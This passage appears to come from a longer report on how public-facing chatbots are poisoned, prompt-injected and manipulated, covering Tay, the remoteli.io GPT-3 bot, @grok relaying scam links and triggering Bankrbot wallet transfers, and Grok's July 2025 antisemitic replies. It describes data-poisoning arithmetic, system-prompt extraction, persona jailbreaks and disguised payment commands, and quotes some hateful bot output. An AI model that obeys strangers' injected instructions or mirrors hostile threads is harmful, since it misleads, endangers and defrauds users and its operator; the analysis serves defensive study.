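Microsoft had some reason to expect better from Tay. In 2014 it had released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China. According to Lee, some 40 million people were using XiaoIce, and its success made the company wonder whether such a bot would be "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment".

XiaoIce was a poor guide to what would happen on Twitter because the two settings differed in several ways. According to a New York Times report quoted by Santa Clara University, young Chinese people messaged XiaoIce on their phones and often turned to it when they had lost a job or were heartbroken. People looking for comfort have little reason to make a bot say something vile, but trolls on Twitter have an audience to entertain, and a screenshot of a bot praising Hitler will entertain that audience more if the bot belongs to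 Microsoft.

XiaoIce also worked in public, talking with 15 million people through the Chinese social network Weibo, according to Vanian. But New America points out that speech is more restricted in China. Those restrictions could deter users from feeding a bot political abuse, and they give the operator a strong reason to watch what it posts. XiaoIce's users did not bring out the kind of behaviour that made Tay notorious, but nobody has separated the effect of these rules from the effects of language, audience and software, so this good record doesn't show that XiaoIce's design was safe.

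Microsoft had limited confidence in the technology. Earlier that month, Lee had told a conference that the company wasn't ready to use the techniques behind XiaoIce in Cortana, its voice assistant.

Bot or Not?, a much smaller project, would have been a better precedent. Anthony Garvan made the online game in 2014. It paired each player with either another player or a bot, and the player had to guess which. The bot reused phrases from its earlier conversations. After the game became popular on Reddit, Garvan tried it, typed "Hi!" and got a racial slur in return. According to a Washington Post article carried by NDTV, he read comments about the game and found that some players had worked out how the bot learned. "A handful of people" had then filled it with racist messages.

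Garvan's case is stronger evidence of learning than anything from Tay's day on Twitter, because the prompt was an innocent greeting, Garvan knew his program stored and reused phrases, and players had described what they were doing. He removed the slurs and changed the game to gently mock anyone who tried to put them back, which solved at least part of the problem.

One person may be enough to corrupt a bot that learns from its users. The developer's blog quotes another programmer whose chatbot became "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on. He checked the logs and traced the problem to a single user who had been ranting about Asians. He left the bot running to see what would happen, and over the following months, as other people talked to it, its racist remarks became rarer but never stopped. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that ordinary conversation dilutes bad material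 slowly and may not remove it.

### How a few people supply much of the material

A handful of users can have this much influence because some people post far more than others. Suppose a bot has 1,000 users and learns equally from every post. Ten users, or 1%, are hostile and send 50 posts each, while the other 990 send one each. The hostile users contribute 500 of the 1,490 posts, or about 34%.

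In general, if a share *p* of users post *k* times as much as everyone else, they supply this fraction of the material:

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

The numerator is the heavy posters' output and the denominator is everybody's. The heavy posters produce half of the total when *k* equals (1 − p)/p. If they make up 1% of users, each must post 99 times as much as each other user, which a person can do in an evening and a script can do in minutes. If they make up 5%, 19 times as much is enough.

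Hostile users can have more influence than their overall share of posts suggests, because a bot that looks up posts to answer a question uses only the ones on that subject. If the ten hostile users all write about one minor celebrity, and only ten ordinary users mention her, once each, the hostile users supply 500 of the 510 posts about her, or 98%. Private individuals and obscure topics are therefore the easiest targets. The bot might seem pleasant on every other subject, so an operator who tests it on popular questions would miss the problem.

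If the bot learns from at most five posts per account, the ten hostile users supply only 50 of 1,040 posts, or just under 5%. But they can evade the limit by opening more accounts. If each ran 50 accounts and posted once from each, their share would return to 34% without any account looking unusually busy.

How far these figures apply to Tay is unknown, because Microsoft did not publish how many messages each person sent or how much weight Tay gave them.

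### Telling helpful users from trolls

An operator who wants a bot to learn from the public has to decide whose contributions to keep. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested several ways of doing this at Meta in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They worked with a classifier, a program that sorts messages into safe and unsafe. Such a classifier could decide which posts a chatbot learns from or check its replies, so anyone who corrupts the classifier can affect the chatbot too.

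In their main experiment, simulated users supplied messages and labelled each one "safe" or "unsafe". Paid workers had written the messages for an earlier project. There were about 20 users, half of them trolls, and each contributed roughly ten messages. The basic troll gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The researchers trained the classifier on all the users' messages and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled ones. They gave safe and unsafe messages equal weight in the score, so a classifier that called everything safe would be wrong half the time.

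With helpful users only, the error rate was 4%. When half the users were basic trolls, it rose to 31%.

The most successful remedy used the trolls' own records against them:

1. Divide the training messages into several parts. For each part, train a classifier on all the others.
2. Have that classifier label the part it has not seen, and note where it disagrees with the users.
3. Work out how often it disagrees with each user. If the rate is above a set limit, discard everything that user supplied.
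4. Go through the remaining users' messages and discard any single message where the classifier and the user disagree.
5. Train the final classifier on what is left.

This works because a single disagreement may only mean that the classifier was wrong or that an honest person slipped. Disagreement on eight messages out of ten is much harder to explain that way. Judging whole users also catches messages that would look acceptable alone, and the later check of single messages deals with people who troll only some of the time.

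The table gives the error rates for different kinds of troll. The last column shows the results after the researchers removed all the bad data, which they could do because they knew who the trolls were.

| What the trolls do | No defence | Check messages only | Check users and messages | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give mostly wrong labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Do the same with messages that are hard to judge | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
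| Call everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Call everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Label carelessly, often at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Send only disguised abuse and call it safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Checking both users and messages matched or beat checking messages alone in every row, and it removed most of the damage from the basic troll. Removing all of a user's messages without checking the remaining ones did worse, with 23% errors against the basic troll, probably because it discarded good data and left bad data behind. Even the best method discarded a lot of useful material. Against the basic troll, it caught 83% of the messages a troll had mislabelled, but these made up only 54% of the messages it removed.

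Ju and colleagues also tried a gentler version that gives each message a trust score. The score is a weighted average of the classifier's agreement with that message's label and its average agreement with the same user's other labels. If the two parts have equal weight, a borderline message with an agreement of 0.6 scores 0.75 when the user's other messages average 0.9, and 0.4 when they average 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier would learn from the message in the first case and ignore it in the second. This version cut the error rate against the basic troll to 15% and did no harm when all the users were helpful.

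The bottom row of the table matters most for a bot like Tay. It covers users the researchers call "gaslight trolls", who send abuse that avoids obvious swear words and mark all of it as safe. The defences produced worse results against these users than doing nothing. The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such disguised abuse, so the classifier had little chance of learning to recognise it and tended to label it safe, as the trolls did.

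People who tweet at a chatbot don't label their messages as acceptable or unacceptable. If the bot learns to talk by imitating them, it in effect treats everything they write as acceptable, which is what a gaslight troll wants. The researchers made the same point about data from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the American public. Paid reviewers judged 31% of the human messages in a sample to be of poor quality, and 42% of those, or about one in eight of all the messages sampled, to be rude or inappropriate.

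The BlenderBot 3 team used a safety classifier that other researchers had already trained on separate data, so trolls could not influence what it classed as offensive. Reviewers marked 527 messages from 81 conversations, and the team compared two ways of finding the bad ones. Judging each message alone again worked less well than also considering the user's other messages. Even without labels, an operator can therefore take a standard of decency from outside the crowd and then use people's records to decide whom to learn from.

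Such records also reduce the influence people gain by posting more than others, because hundreds of hostile messages from one account leave plenty of evidence. Spreading the messages over many new accounts hides the pattern, so an operator would have to give new accounts little or no weight. A troll could still behave well for months before turning hostile. The method could also harm honest people. If the classifier often mistakes their dialect for abuse, for instance, their whole record would be treated as suspect.

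Ju and colleagues tested a single round of learning, in English. They did not test whether mistakes would grow or fade over repeated rounds, which a live bot goes through as it learns from reactions to its own posts.

### Learning since Tay

Microsoft became more cautious after 2016. Horvitz told Fortune that the company released its later chatbots slowly and monitored them closely. One of them, Zo, avoided contentious subjects such as politics and religion.

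The large language models behind current bots also learn on a different schedule. Their developers generally train a model, release it and leave it unchanged until the next version, so new posts don't change it in the meantime. The bot can still seem to learn within a thread, because earlier posts are in its context, but that effect ends when those posts drop out. Developers may add public posts and conversations to the training data for a later version, as X tells its users it may do for Grok. The delay gives developers time to remove abuse before training on it. It also makes a recurring problem in the bot's replies harder to trace, since the posts that led to it may be months old.

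Developers also train models on people's ratings of answers, such as a thumbs up or down. Research in 2025 showed that a small number of users, with no special access, can exploit this to change a model for everyone. They prompt the model until it produces the claim they want to spread, and reward that answer whenever it appears. If the developer then trains on those ratings, the model becomes more likely to repeat the claim to people who never asked for it.

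Most people never rate an answer, so a small group can skew ratings even more easily than it can skew posts. A filter for abusive language won't help much, because a false claim can be polite and plausible. Counting likes as ratings would give the most influence to whichever group showed up in the largest numbers to like a public reply bot's answers, though an operator might be tempted to do it because likes are plentiful and free.

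## Bots that act on instructions found in posts

If a bot copies or obeys what people write, a crowd can control what it posts without teaching it anything. Companies ran bots with this weakness well before they connected their bots to language models.

### Campaigns that copied the public

In November 2014 the New England Patriots, an American football team, thanked fans for helping their Twitter account reach a million followers. Software added each fan's username to a picture of the back of a team jersey and posted the picture from the team's account. One username was racist. Associated Press' *Patriots apologize after thanking racist tweeter* reported that the team had sent thousands of these tweets in a night, and that it deleted the racist one and apologised, saying "Our filtering system failed". MarTech's *Patriots’ #1MillionPatriots Twitter Celebration Interrupted By A Racist Troll*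 blamed the automation, since such software doesn't always recognise a troll.

The Patriots had chosen the picture, the message and the occasion, and the username was the only part the public supplied. Twitter limits usernames to 15 characters, but one still put a slur under the team's name.

In 2015, Coca-Cola's #MakeItHappy campaign took unpleasant tweets and rearranged their text into cute pictures made of letters and symbols, which the company's account then posted. A staff member at the news and gossip site Gawker realised that @CocaCola would publish a white nationalist slogan in the shape of a balloon dog. Gawker then built a bot that tweeted passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf* and replied to its own tweets with the campaign's hashtag, according to the Washington Post article on NDTV. Coca-Cola republished several passages before the campaign ended.

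A list of banned words could have caught the username on the jersey, but it would have caught less of Hitler's autobiography, much of which contains no banned word. Tay's "repeat after me" function had the same weakness a year later. In each case, people had to supply the offensive text themselves, whereas a bot that follows instructions can write it for them.

### The remote-work bot

Remoteli.io, a site that collects remote job listings, ran a Twitter bot that used OpenAI's GPT-3 language model to praise remote work. Willison wrote that the bot replied to any mention of remote work and that the company released it on 15 September 2022. The AI Incident Database's *GPT-3-Based Twitter Bot Hijacked Using Prompt Injection Attacks* gives the same date for the attack, so people may have taken over the bot within a day of its release.

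Twitter users took control of a remote work bot by writing tweets that told it to drop its task and do something else. Gizmodo's *Users Exploit a Twitter Remote Work Bot* reported that some got it to claim responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster. When somebody asked it for a threat against the president, the bot said that "we" would overthrow him if he did not support remote work.

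The bot's threat also promoted the product, apparently because the model followed both the stranger's order and the company's standing instructions. Another user got the bot to reveal those instructions, which The Decoder reproduced. The bot was to be positive about remote work and write as "we".

Hundreds of people tried prompt injection on a GPT-3 Twitter bot, and it soon shut down, according to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022). The trick needed no programming, and because the bot answered in public, anyone who saw a successful attempt could copy it. Attackers would have had much less to learn from if the bot had answered privately.

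Researchers at Preamble, an AI safety company, had already described the flaw in a paper, and the data scientist Riley Goodside had demonstrated it on Twitter a few days before the attack. Willison named it prompt injection, after an older attack called SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a form that expects something like a name or address.

Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he had no reliable defence against the attack, although programmers know how to stop SQL injection. Ars Technica quotes a researcher called Glyph, who explained that the older attacks exploit syntax mistakes, which programmers can correct, whereas instructions to a language model have no formal syntax. People suggested putting strangers' text in quotation marks or using a second model to look for attacks. Gizmodo compared these remedies to sticking plasters,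 and Willison gave an example in which the attacker's text also addressed the second model and misled it into finding nothing wrong.

Willison told Ars Technica that the damage from an attack depends on who sees the output. If only the person using the tool sees it, the attack probably doesn't matter. But a public bot's replies are visible to everyone, and the attacker often wants other people to see them. Remoteli.io mostly suffered embarrassment, but its bot had threatened a president from the company's account.

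### Separating the request from the rest

In a bot like remoteli.io's, the software adds a stranger's tweet to the operator's fixed instructions, and the combined text has no reliable marker of where one ends and the other begins. If the tweet cancels an earlier instruction, the model may treat it as a correction by the same author.

Developers have since added role markers and training that make crude attacks harder. But *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that the markers "do not create a hard security boundary". This is partly because models also infer who is speaking from writing style, which can outweigh the markers, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found.

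Conventional software avoids the problem by keeping commands and data apart. The designer of a customer database, for example, can make sure that nothing typed in the surname box runs as a command. A reply bot can't work this way, because a stranger's post such as "What is a basis point?" is both data and an instruction to explain something. A bot that ignored all instructions from strangers couldn't answer anything.

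The designer has to separate the request from the other text strangers write. The bot should obey the request within the operator's limits, read the rest of the thread for information, and treat quoted material, including anything the requester has pasted in, as something to discuss. Even an operator who has decided that the requester may instruct the bot still needs a way to tell which words are the request.

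The platform knows which account wrote each post, so its software can reliably label the post that tagged the bot and mark all the others as background. Within a single post, it has much less information for telling the requester's own instructions from copied material. A requester may paste in a paragraph without quotation marks or attach a screenshot that contains instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that images, video and audio can all contain instructions.

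Even with correct labels, a harder problem would remain, because the same words can be an instruction in one exchange and information in another. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) therefore defines two components of each message, both of which depend on context. The instruction component is the behaviour the message calls for, and the data component is the content the model processes without acting on it. In the paper's example, an operator forbids a model to share a project's details outside the organisation, and the model then reads an email. If the user has asked for a summary, the email is only something to report. In another context, the same email is an order to share the details, which the model should refuse because the operator's rule ranks higher.

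The same thing happens on a public thread. Suppose people are discussing a flood relief meeting, and D writes, "Post the organiser's phone number." D hasn't tagged the bot, but B has, and the bot's software has collected both posts.

| What B asks the bot | What D's sentence becomes | A sensible reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Translate the last comment into Polish" | Text to translate | The sentence in Polish, and no number |
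| "What are people saying here?" | Information about the thread | A summary that mentions D's wish for a number |
| "Can you help him?" | The content of B's request | The number, if the organiser has published it for this purpose |
| "Do whatever people here ask" | One of many orders that B may not have read | A question about which one B means |

Users normally ask bots about other people's comments with requests like "Can you help him?", and a bot that couldn't tell which comment was meant would seem broken. Designers therefore can't simply forbid bots to act on other people's posts. A better rule is that an instruction in someone else's comment carries no more authority than the user who points the bot to it has. For example, if the operator doesn't let a user get a private person's number by asking directly, the bot should also refuse when the user points it to a comment asking for that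 number.

Treating every instruction in a thread as the user's own is riskier, because the user who tags the bot may not know what the thread says. The threads that Migliarini and colleagues collected were most often three posts long, but some ran to about 4,000, and a user who tags a bot at the end of a thread that long won't have approved everything in it.

A comment's grammar doesn't help much in deciding whether a bot should act on it. Suppose someone asks the bot how high the water rose, and another participant adds, "He means the 2019 flood." This should change the answer even though it isn't a command. "Use the 2019 figures" is a command with the same effect. The bot should probably follow both if they fit what the requester meant, and neither if the participant is trying to make it answer a different question. A bot that ignored every imperative would miss useful corrections and still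 accept misleading statements.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a more flexible policy in which the system first finds any new instructions inside the data, then decides whether to follow them. Both steps require judging meaning, so an attacker can try to mislead the system at either. The paper treats separating instructions from data as an open research problem and qualifies the goal with "if attainable". That doubt seems justified for reply bots, because their job is to interpret what people in a thread want.

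Separation also doesn't help when the request itself is abusive. Migliarini and colleagues found that @grok was generally robust against direct abuse, but people got harmful replies without any technical trick by asking it to adopt a persona or a style. The researchers concluded that such requests led the model to prioritize following instructions over its safety guidelines. In those cases the bot may have identified the request correctly, but it should have refused it.

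### Scam links under a trusted name

In September 2025 Nati Tal, head of the security research group Guardio Labs, described how scammers were using @grok to spread malicious links. They paid X to promote video posts with adult content as bait. According to The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025), X allows only text, images and video in promoted posts, which makes it harder to advertise a harmful site. ThaiCERT's *Malicious Actors Exploit X’s Grok AI to Spread Harmful Links* (2025) explains that the scammers put their link in a part of the post that X did not scan. From another account, they asked @grok about the video, and it repeated the link in its reply.

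The scammers asked @grok a question that an honest viewer might ask, and it answered from the post, apparently correctly. They did not need to override the system prompt or hide an instruction in the thread. Even a bot that perfectly separated requests from quoted material could have made the same mistake, because it would have treated the link as information and passed it on. The failure is more like Coca-Cola's than remoteli.io's, though @grok's reply put readers at risk, while Coca-Cola's account embarrassed its owner.

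@grok posted a clickable link where the scammers' advertisement could not, and did so under the name of the platform's own assistant. Knowles (2025) reported in *Cybercriminals using AI on X to lure users into clicking bad links* that the links looked trustworthy and appeared at the very top of a conversation.

The scammers also paid to promote these posts, which drew hundreds of thousands of impressions. An impression only means that a post appeared on someone's screen. Far fewer people must have clicked, but the scheme could be profitable even if only a tiny fraction did.

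Tal told X about the problem, according to ForkLog, and Knowles, a reporter at a Chicago television station, was still warning viewers about it in late December. A simple fix would be for X to apply its rules for an advertisement to the bot's replies beneath it. If X doesn't let an advertiser post a link, its bot shouldn't supply the link on request. This would occasionally deny someone a genuine source for a video, but that seems a minor loss under a paid post.

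### A bot that took orders from another bot

Bankrbot is an automated account on X that handles cryptocurrency. People can tell it in a post to trade, send money or create a new token, a digital coin that others can buy and sell. It automatically opens a wallet to hold such coins for each X account that interacts with it. For a time, Bankrbot accepted replies from xAI's @grok account as commands, although its operator, Bankr, has no connection with xAI.

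On 7 March 2025, the day @grok began answering the public, an X user asked it to name a token for Bankrbot to create. @grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankrbot created it. Accounts differ on whose instruction Bankrbot followed. Peaster (2025) wrote in *The Bankr $DRB Surge* that the user launched the token after @grok had named it. The Block reported in *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) that Bankrbot acted on @grok's reply. Privy, which supplied the wallets, says in its promotional *BankrBot case study* (2025) that @grok launched the token itself.

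Bankrbot seems to have at least recorded @grok as the creator, because the creator's share of the trading fees went into a wallet in @grok's name. At that time, Bankrbot required anyone who created a token to hold five million of Bankr's own tokens, and @grok's wallet did not have enough. The Block reports that someone from Bankrbot's community sent them, which in effect gave @grok a permission that its operator had never requested.

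Within three days DRB had a market value of $38 million, and people had used @grok's suggestions to launch 16 more tokens. The first loss came on the day of the launch, when a user prompted @grok into handing over about 4 ETH, Ethereum's currency, from the fees it had earned. Bankr responded by making Bankrbot ignore @grok. Bankr's founder, who goes by Deployer, told The Block that @grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet".

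The wallet kept collecting fees, more than $600,000 in the following week by Peaster's count. Only one rule in Bankrbot's software now protected the wallet from anyone who could get @grok to write a command. Bankr later rewrote the software and left the rule out, as Deployer admitted after the second loss.

That loss came on 4 May 2026. An attacker posted a disguised payment instruction, and @grok replied with the instruction in plain English, addressed to Bankrbot. Bankrbot then sent three billion DRB from @grok's wallet to the attacker's. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* valued the tokens at $155,000 to $200,000, and the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a nearly identical range. Deployer said 80% of the money had been returned and Bankr would discuss the other 20% with DRB's community. Some reports described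 the part the attacker kept as an informal reward for finding the flaw.

@grok's only part in the May payment was to post a readable version of a garbled message, which is a common and usually harmless task. Bankrbot made the payment because it checked which account had posted the command and took that as proof that the account's owner wanted it. That assumption is usually safe for a person's account but nearly always wrong for a public reply bot, since strangers determine much of what the bot posts. As a result, anyone who could tag @grok could try to spend from its wallet.

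xAI could have reduced the risk by stopping @grok from tagging other automated accounts or by checking its replies for text that looks like a command. But it could not have known about every program that reads @grok's posts, and it need not have asked for this wallet, because Bankrbot opened one for any account that interacted with it. Most of the responsibility therefore seems to lie with Bankr, which built the connection between a public post and a payment and had already seen it fail once.

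Bankr has since put a stronger block on @grok's account and pointed owners to a setting that stops Bankrbot from acting on their replies on X. The block covers only one account, so any other reply bot with a wallet would need its own. CryptoSlate recommended controls that don't depend on how a model reads a post: a list of approved recipients, a spending limit, and fresh confirmation from a person before money moves. Ordinary code can enforce all of these. An approved list that left out the attacker's wallet would have stopped the May transfer, whatever @grok had written.

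Such controls make the service less convenient, and Bankrbot's appeal was that users could get it to act with a single post. An operator could still let users create a token or check a price with one post, and require confirmation only for payments to new recipients.

Later in May, an attacker got into 14 Bankr users' wallets and took roughly $150,000, according to *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack*. Bankr paused transactions and promised to repay the victims. It told them to abandon the wallets, because the attacker might have their seed phrases, the lists of words that give full control of a wallet. Blocking @grok would not protect those owners, because anyone with a seed phrase can move the money without posting anything.

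## How the system prompt lets a thread set the bot's tone: Grok in 2025

A thread can change a bot's reply even if nobody in it gives the bot instructions. A language model tends to write something hostile when the posts above a request are hostile, and the operator's system prompt can weaken or strengthen that tendency. For most of a day in July 2025, Grok's system prompt strengthened it, and the account publicly praised Adolf Hitler.

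### How a model picks up the manner of a thread

A language model predicts each word from everything in its context, so both the tone and the content of a thread affect the reply. People usually answer a formal letter formally and often answer insults with insults, and a model learns both patterns from its training text. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who once worked at Twitter, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a model trained on hateful material may "mimic the style and substance of the worst offenders on the internet".

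Developers counter this with post-training, a later stage of training that adjusts the model to prefer some kinds of answer over others. This gives the model a default manner, which it usually keeps even when a requester is rude. The system prompt pushes the model towards or away from that default. In an angry thread, the model is more likely to reply angrily if the operator tells it to match people's tone than if the operator tells it to stay calm whatever people have written.

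These instructions are imprecise. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word. An operator who asks for bluntness may therefore also get what often accompanies it in the training text, including bigotry from parts of the internet.

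Tone can also build on itself. The model continues its own words as well as other people's, so a reply that opens in a sneering tone will probably continue in it. Once posted, that reply may also be in the context when the next person tags the bot.

### From 4 July to 8 July

On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that people would notice a difference. Fast Company (2025) reported that the next day the bot told one user that knowing about Hollywood's "anti-white stereotypes" and "forced diversity" spoils films. When another user pressed it to name the group responsible, it pointed to "Jewish executives". In June, according to eWeek, the bot had posted that claims of "Jewish control" were antisemitic.

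Business Today's *Elon Musk's Grok gets updated to become a 'politically incorrect' chatbot* (2025) reported that by Sunday evening xAI had changed the published system prompt. The new text instructed the model to assume that subjective views from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that Grok then cited the conservative Heritage Foundation in telling one user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental".

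At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated the code that prepares material for the model, and the worst replies came the next day.

The exchange began with bait from a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg, which called children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). @grok said a woman in a screenshot from a video was Steinberg and accused her of celebrating the deaths. It added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say", echoing an antisemitic meme about Jewish names. NPR found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok, posted in 2021, four years before the flood, and the woman in it seemed to have no connection with the account.

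Several people asked the bot what it meant by the surname, and it answered with stereotypes about Jews. Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, wrote that "incredible things are happening". Under his post, somebody asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and the bot chose Hitler. When a user asked why Hitler would be effective, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps.

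The bot also began calling itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*, and later described its use of the name as satire. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. Other users had it write about raping and killing a man named Will Stancil. Mint's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* quotes Stancil as saying there were "hundreds and hundreds" of such posts.

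Correcting the bot did not stop it. CBS News found that it several times admitted it had misidentified the woman, then went back to attacking "Steinberg", sometimes later in the same conversation. This is plausible behaviour for a program that continues the text it is given, because a correction adds one sensible post to the context but leaves the hostile ones there.

xAI deleted many of the replies and, the same day, removed the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt. By the afternoon the account had stopped answering in text and was posting only images, and later it stopped posting those too. xAI's figure of 16 hours puts the end of the faulty code at about 3 p.m. Pacific time, or 6 p.m. in New York. At around that time, by Czopek's timeline, the bot called its earlier posts an "unacceptable error". xAI's own account has staff noticing the replies that morning, so the bot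 apparently went on posting for several hours after the company knew about the problem.

Musk's explanation on Wednesday was that the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated".

### The instructions that xAI blamed

xAI published a longer explanation late on Friday night in California, which was already 12 July in much of the world. It blamed the old instructions that the update had brought back, which made @grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. To find the lines responsible, xAI ran ablations, experiments in which engineers take out one part of a system at a time and see whether the fault goes away. It named three lines but did not publish the results.

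None of the three mentions Jews or Hitler, and their only reference to politics is the phrase "politically correct". They could still do harm. Suppose a town closes its swimming pool. Somebody posts the news, a dozen people hint that a minority is to blame without naming it, and one of them asks the bot, "Who's really behind this?"

One line of the system prompt said the bot tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". In a thread about parking fines, this might produce a blunt joke about the council. In the pool thread, the obvious objection to the hints is that they are bigoted, and the line could lead the model to dismiss that objection as squeamishness and treat an offensive answer as an honest one.

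Another line read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." This told the bot to copy a post's tone as well as its language. Replying in the same language is nearly always right, but matching the tone is often a mistake. The pool thread is contemptuous, and a bot that adopts that tone is less likely to tell people they are mistaken. xAI concluded that this line made the bot prioritize agreeing with earlier posts over responding responsibly or refusing.

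The remaining line began, "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", and told the bot not to repeat information already in the post. The ban on repetition is sensible for short replies. But the humans in the pool thread are all hinting at a minority, and they wouldn't find a dull answer about the council's budget engaging. A bot that can't repeat the hints has to add something, and the obvious addition is the minority's name. The remark about Steinberg's surname may have come about this way, since it added something new that fitted a hostile thread, though xAI did not explain that reply.

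The three instructions would also reinforce one another. A bot told only to copy tone might be rude about the council, while one told only to be unafraid to offend might say something tactless in an otherwise calm reply. Together, the instructions encouraged the bot to join in, go further than the last person and ignore anyone who objected.

xAI said it had removed the old code and restructured the system. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* printed some of the revised instructions. They told the model to assume that X users, as well as the media, were biased. If someone tried to force a partisan answer or a particular format on a subjective political question, the model could ignore the restriction. This took some authority away from the requester. A person who demanded the name of the worst religion in one word could no longer count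 on getting one.

### How much was the crowd's doing

Musk and xAI both put some of the blame on what people had posted, with some justification. A troll posted the bait about the flood. Whoever asked the question beneath Torba's post framed Jews as a "problem" and practically asked for Hitler by name. The people who had the bot write about assaulting Stancil did so deliberately.

But X had plenty of trolls in June, when the bot was still calling such claims antisemitic. Trolls were also there after the repair, and when they asked for "MechaHitler" to return, the account replied that the name had been a bug, Engadget reported. The crowd probably changed much less in those weeks than the bot did, which points to the operator as the main cause. The people who asked what the surname remark meant weren't necessarily hostile, but they still got stereotypes. Engadget noted that some of the Nazi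 references came without any prompting.

xAI, as the operator, also played a larger part than its explanation suggests. The reply about "Jewish executives" appeared two days before the faulty update, so the 16 hours of old code can't account for it. xAI has not explained that reply separately.

xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage that Wccftech quoted. Musk contradicted this on the same day. In a post reproduced by Maginative, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the large model that xAI trains before it writes any instructions for the bot.

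Outside experts mostly sided with Musk on this point. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quoted, thought it was credulous to blame a prompt change, because nobody could push other companies' models into Nazism with such a small one. He argued that even if the prompt unlocked the behaviour, that showed xAI had a looser approach to safety. Messing thought a change in training was a more likely cause than one line in a prompt. He said that relying on that line alone to keep the bot from Nazi rhetoric would be like attaching a plane's wings "with duct tape".

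Bicking's argument is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out the prompt as a cause. A weakly trained model may behave well until an instruction exposes the weakness, in which case both the training and the instruction are causes. The worst replies started and stopped suddenly, which fits a change in instructions better than a change in training, which takes longer to make and to undo. Messing was also speaking before xAI released its explanation, and he was referring to the published line about politically incorrect claims.

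That published line had misled many people, including Willison, who at first guessed that it and the line about biased media had caused the problem. After reading xAI's account, he searched the history of the published prompts for the sentence about not being afraid to offend. He reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025) that it had never been there, so anyone who checked xAI's public files on 8 July would not have found it.

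This evidence best supports blaming both the crowd, which chose the targets and supplied much of the language, and xAI, which made a bot that would go along with it. Such crowd behavior is normal on a large platform, as Microsoft had learned with Tay. It is harder to judge how much of xAI's share belongs to the instructions and how much to the training. The company could help by publishing its ablations, which would show how the same threads turned out with each line of the system prompt removed.

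### Coarse replies over seven months

The events of 8 July were extreme, but @grok copied the tone of threads in milder ways for much of the year. The best evidence comes from Migliarini and colleagues, whose dataset covers March to early October 2025. It contains 182,707 threads with 1,098,394 posts, including the bot's replies, from about 241,000 accounts.

The researchers searched for @grok's replies in six-hour periods, usually taking up to 300 conversations from each. They traced each reply back up its thread to recover what people had written before it, and could rebuild about 90% of the threads completely. They then ran the bot's replies through Detoxify, a program that scores text for several kinds of abuse, and three people read every reply that scored above a set threshold.

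Detoxify flagged 366 replies, or 0.09% of those the bot wrote.

| Type of reply | Number flagged |
|---|---|
| Obscene | 150 |
| Generally toxic | 117 |
| Insulting | 63 |
| Sexually explicit | 36 |
| Threatening | 0 |
| Attacking a person's identity, such as religion or race | 0 |
| Severely toxic | 0 |

The bot rarely produced such language unprompted. In many cases, a user had asked for a persona, as with the condolence message in the voice of Snoop Dogg.

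In other cases, the bot copied a user's tone without being asked to. One person asked why a dead animal's feet were moving in boiling water, then swore at the bot and used a slur. The bot correctly explained that heat acts on the proteins in muscle, but it used slang and swore too. The researchers call this tone mirroring. The person who had sworn was perhaps not offended, but anyone else reading the thread saw the same language.

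Persona requests and mirroring call for different remedies. An operator can tell the model which characters to refuse, or let it play a character only when the subject is harmless. For example, the model could explain the tides as a pirate but not give a flood warning as a comedian, which might hurt someone. Mirroring involves no request that the model could refuse, so the operator has to set the bot's tone in advance and train the model to keep to it when people are rude.

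The researchers found that when people tried to provoke the bot, it usually gave a neutral or playful answer and changed the subject. In one thread, a user called it an "unsouled machine" and asked how the heroine of a children's cartoon would handle "jewish subversion" in her kingdom. The bot cheerfully discussed the heroine and said the phrase didn't belong in her world.

One of the coarse replies in the collection, which opens by calling the user a "dipshit", dates from 17 March, almost four months before the faulty update. xAI described the lines it blamed in July as old ones, so the bot may already have been using them in March. Or the model may have sworn back without being told to. xAI did not start publishing its prompts until May, so the published prompts don't show which explanation is right.

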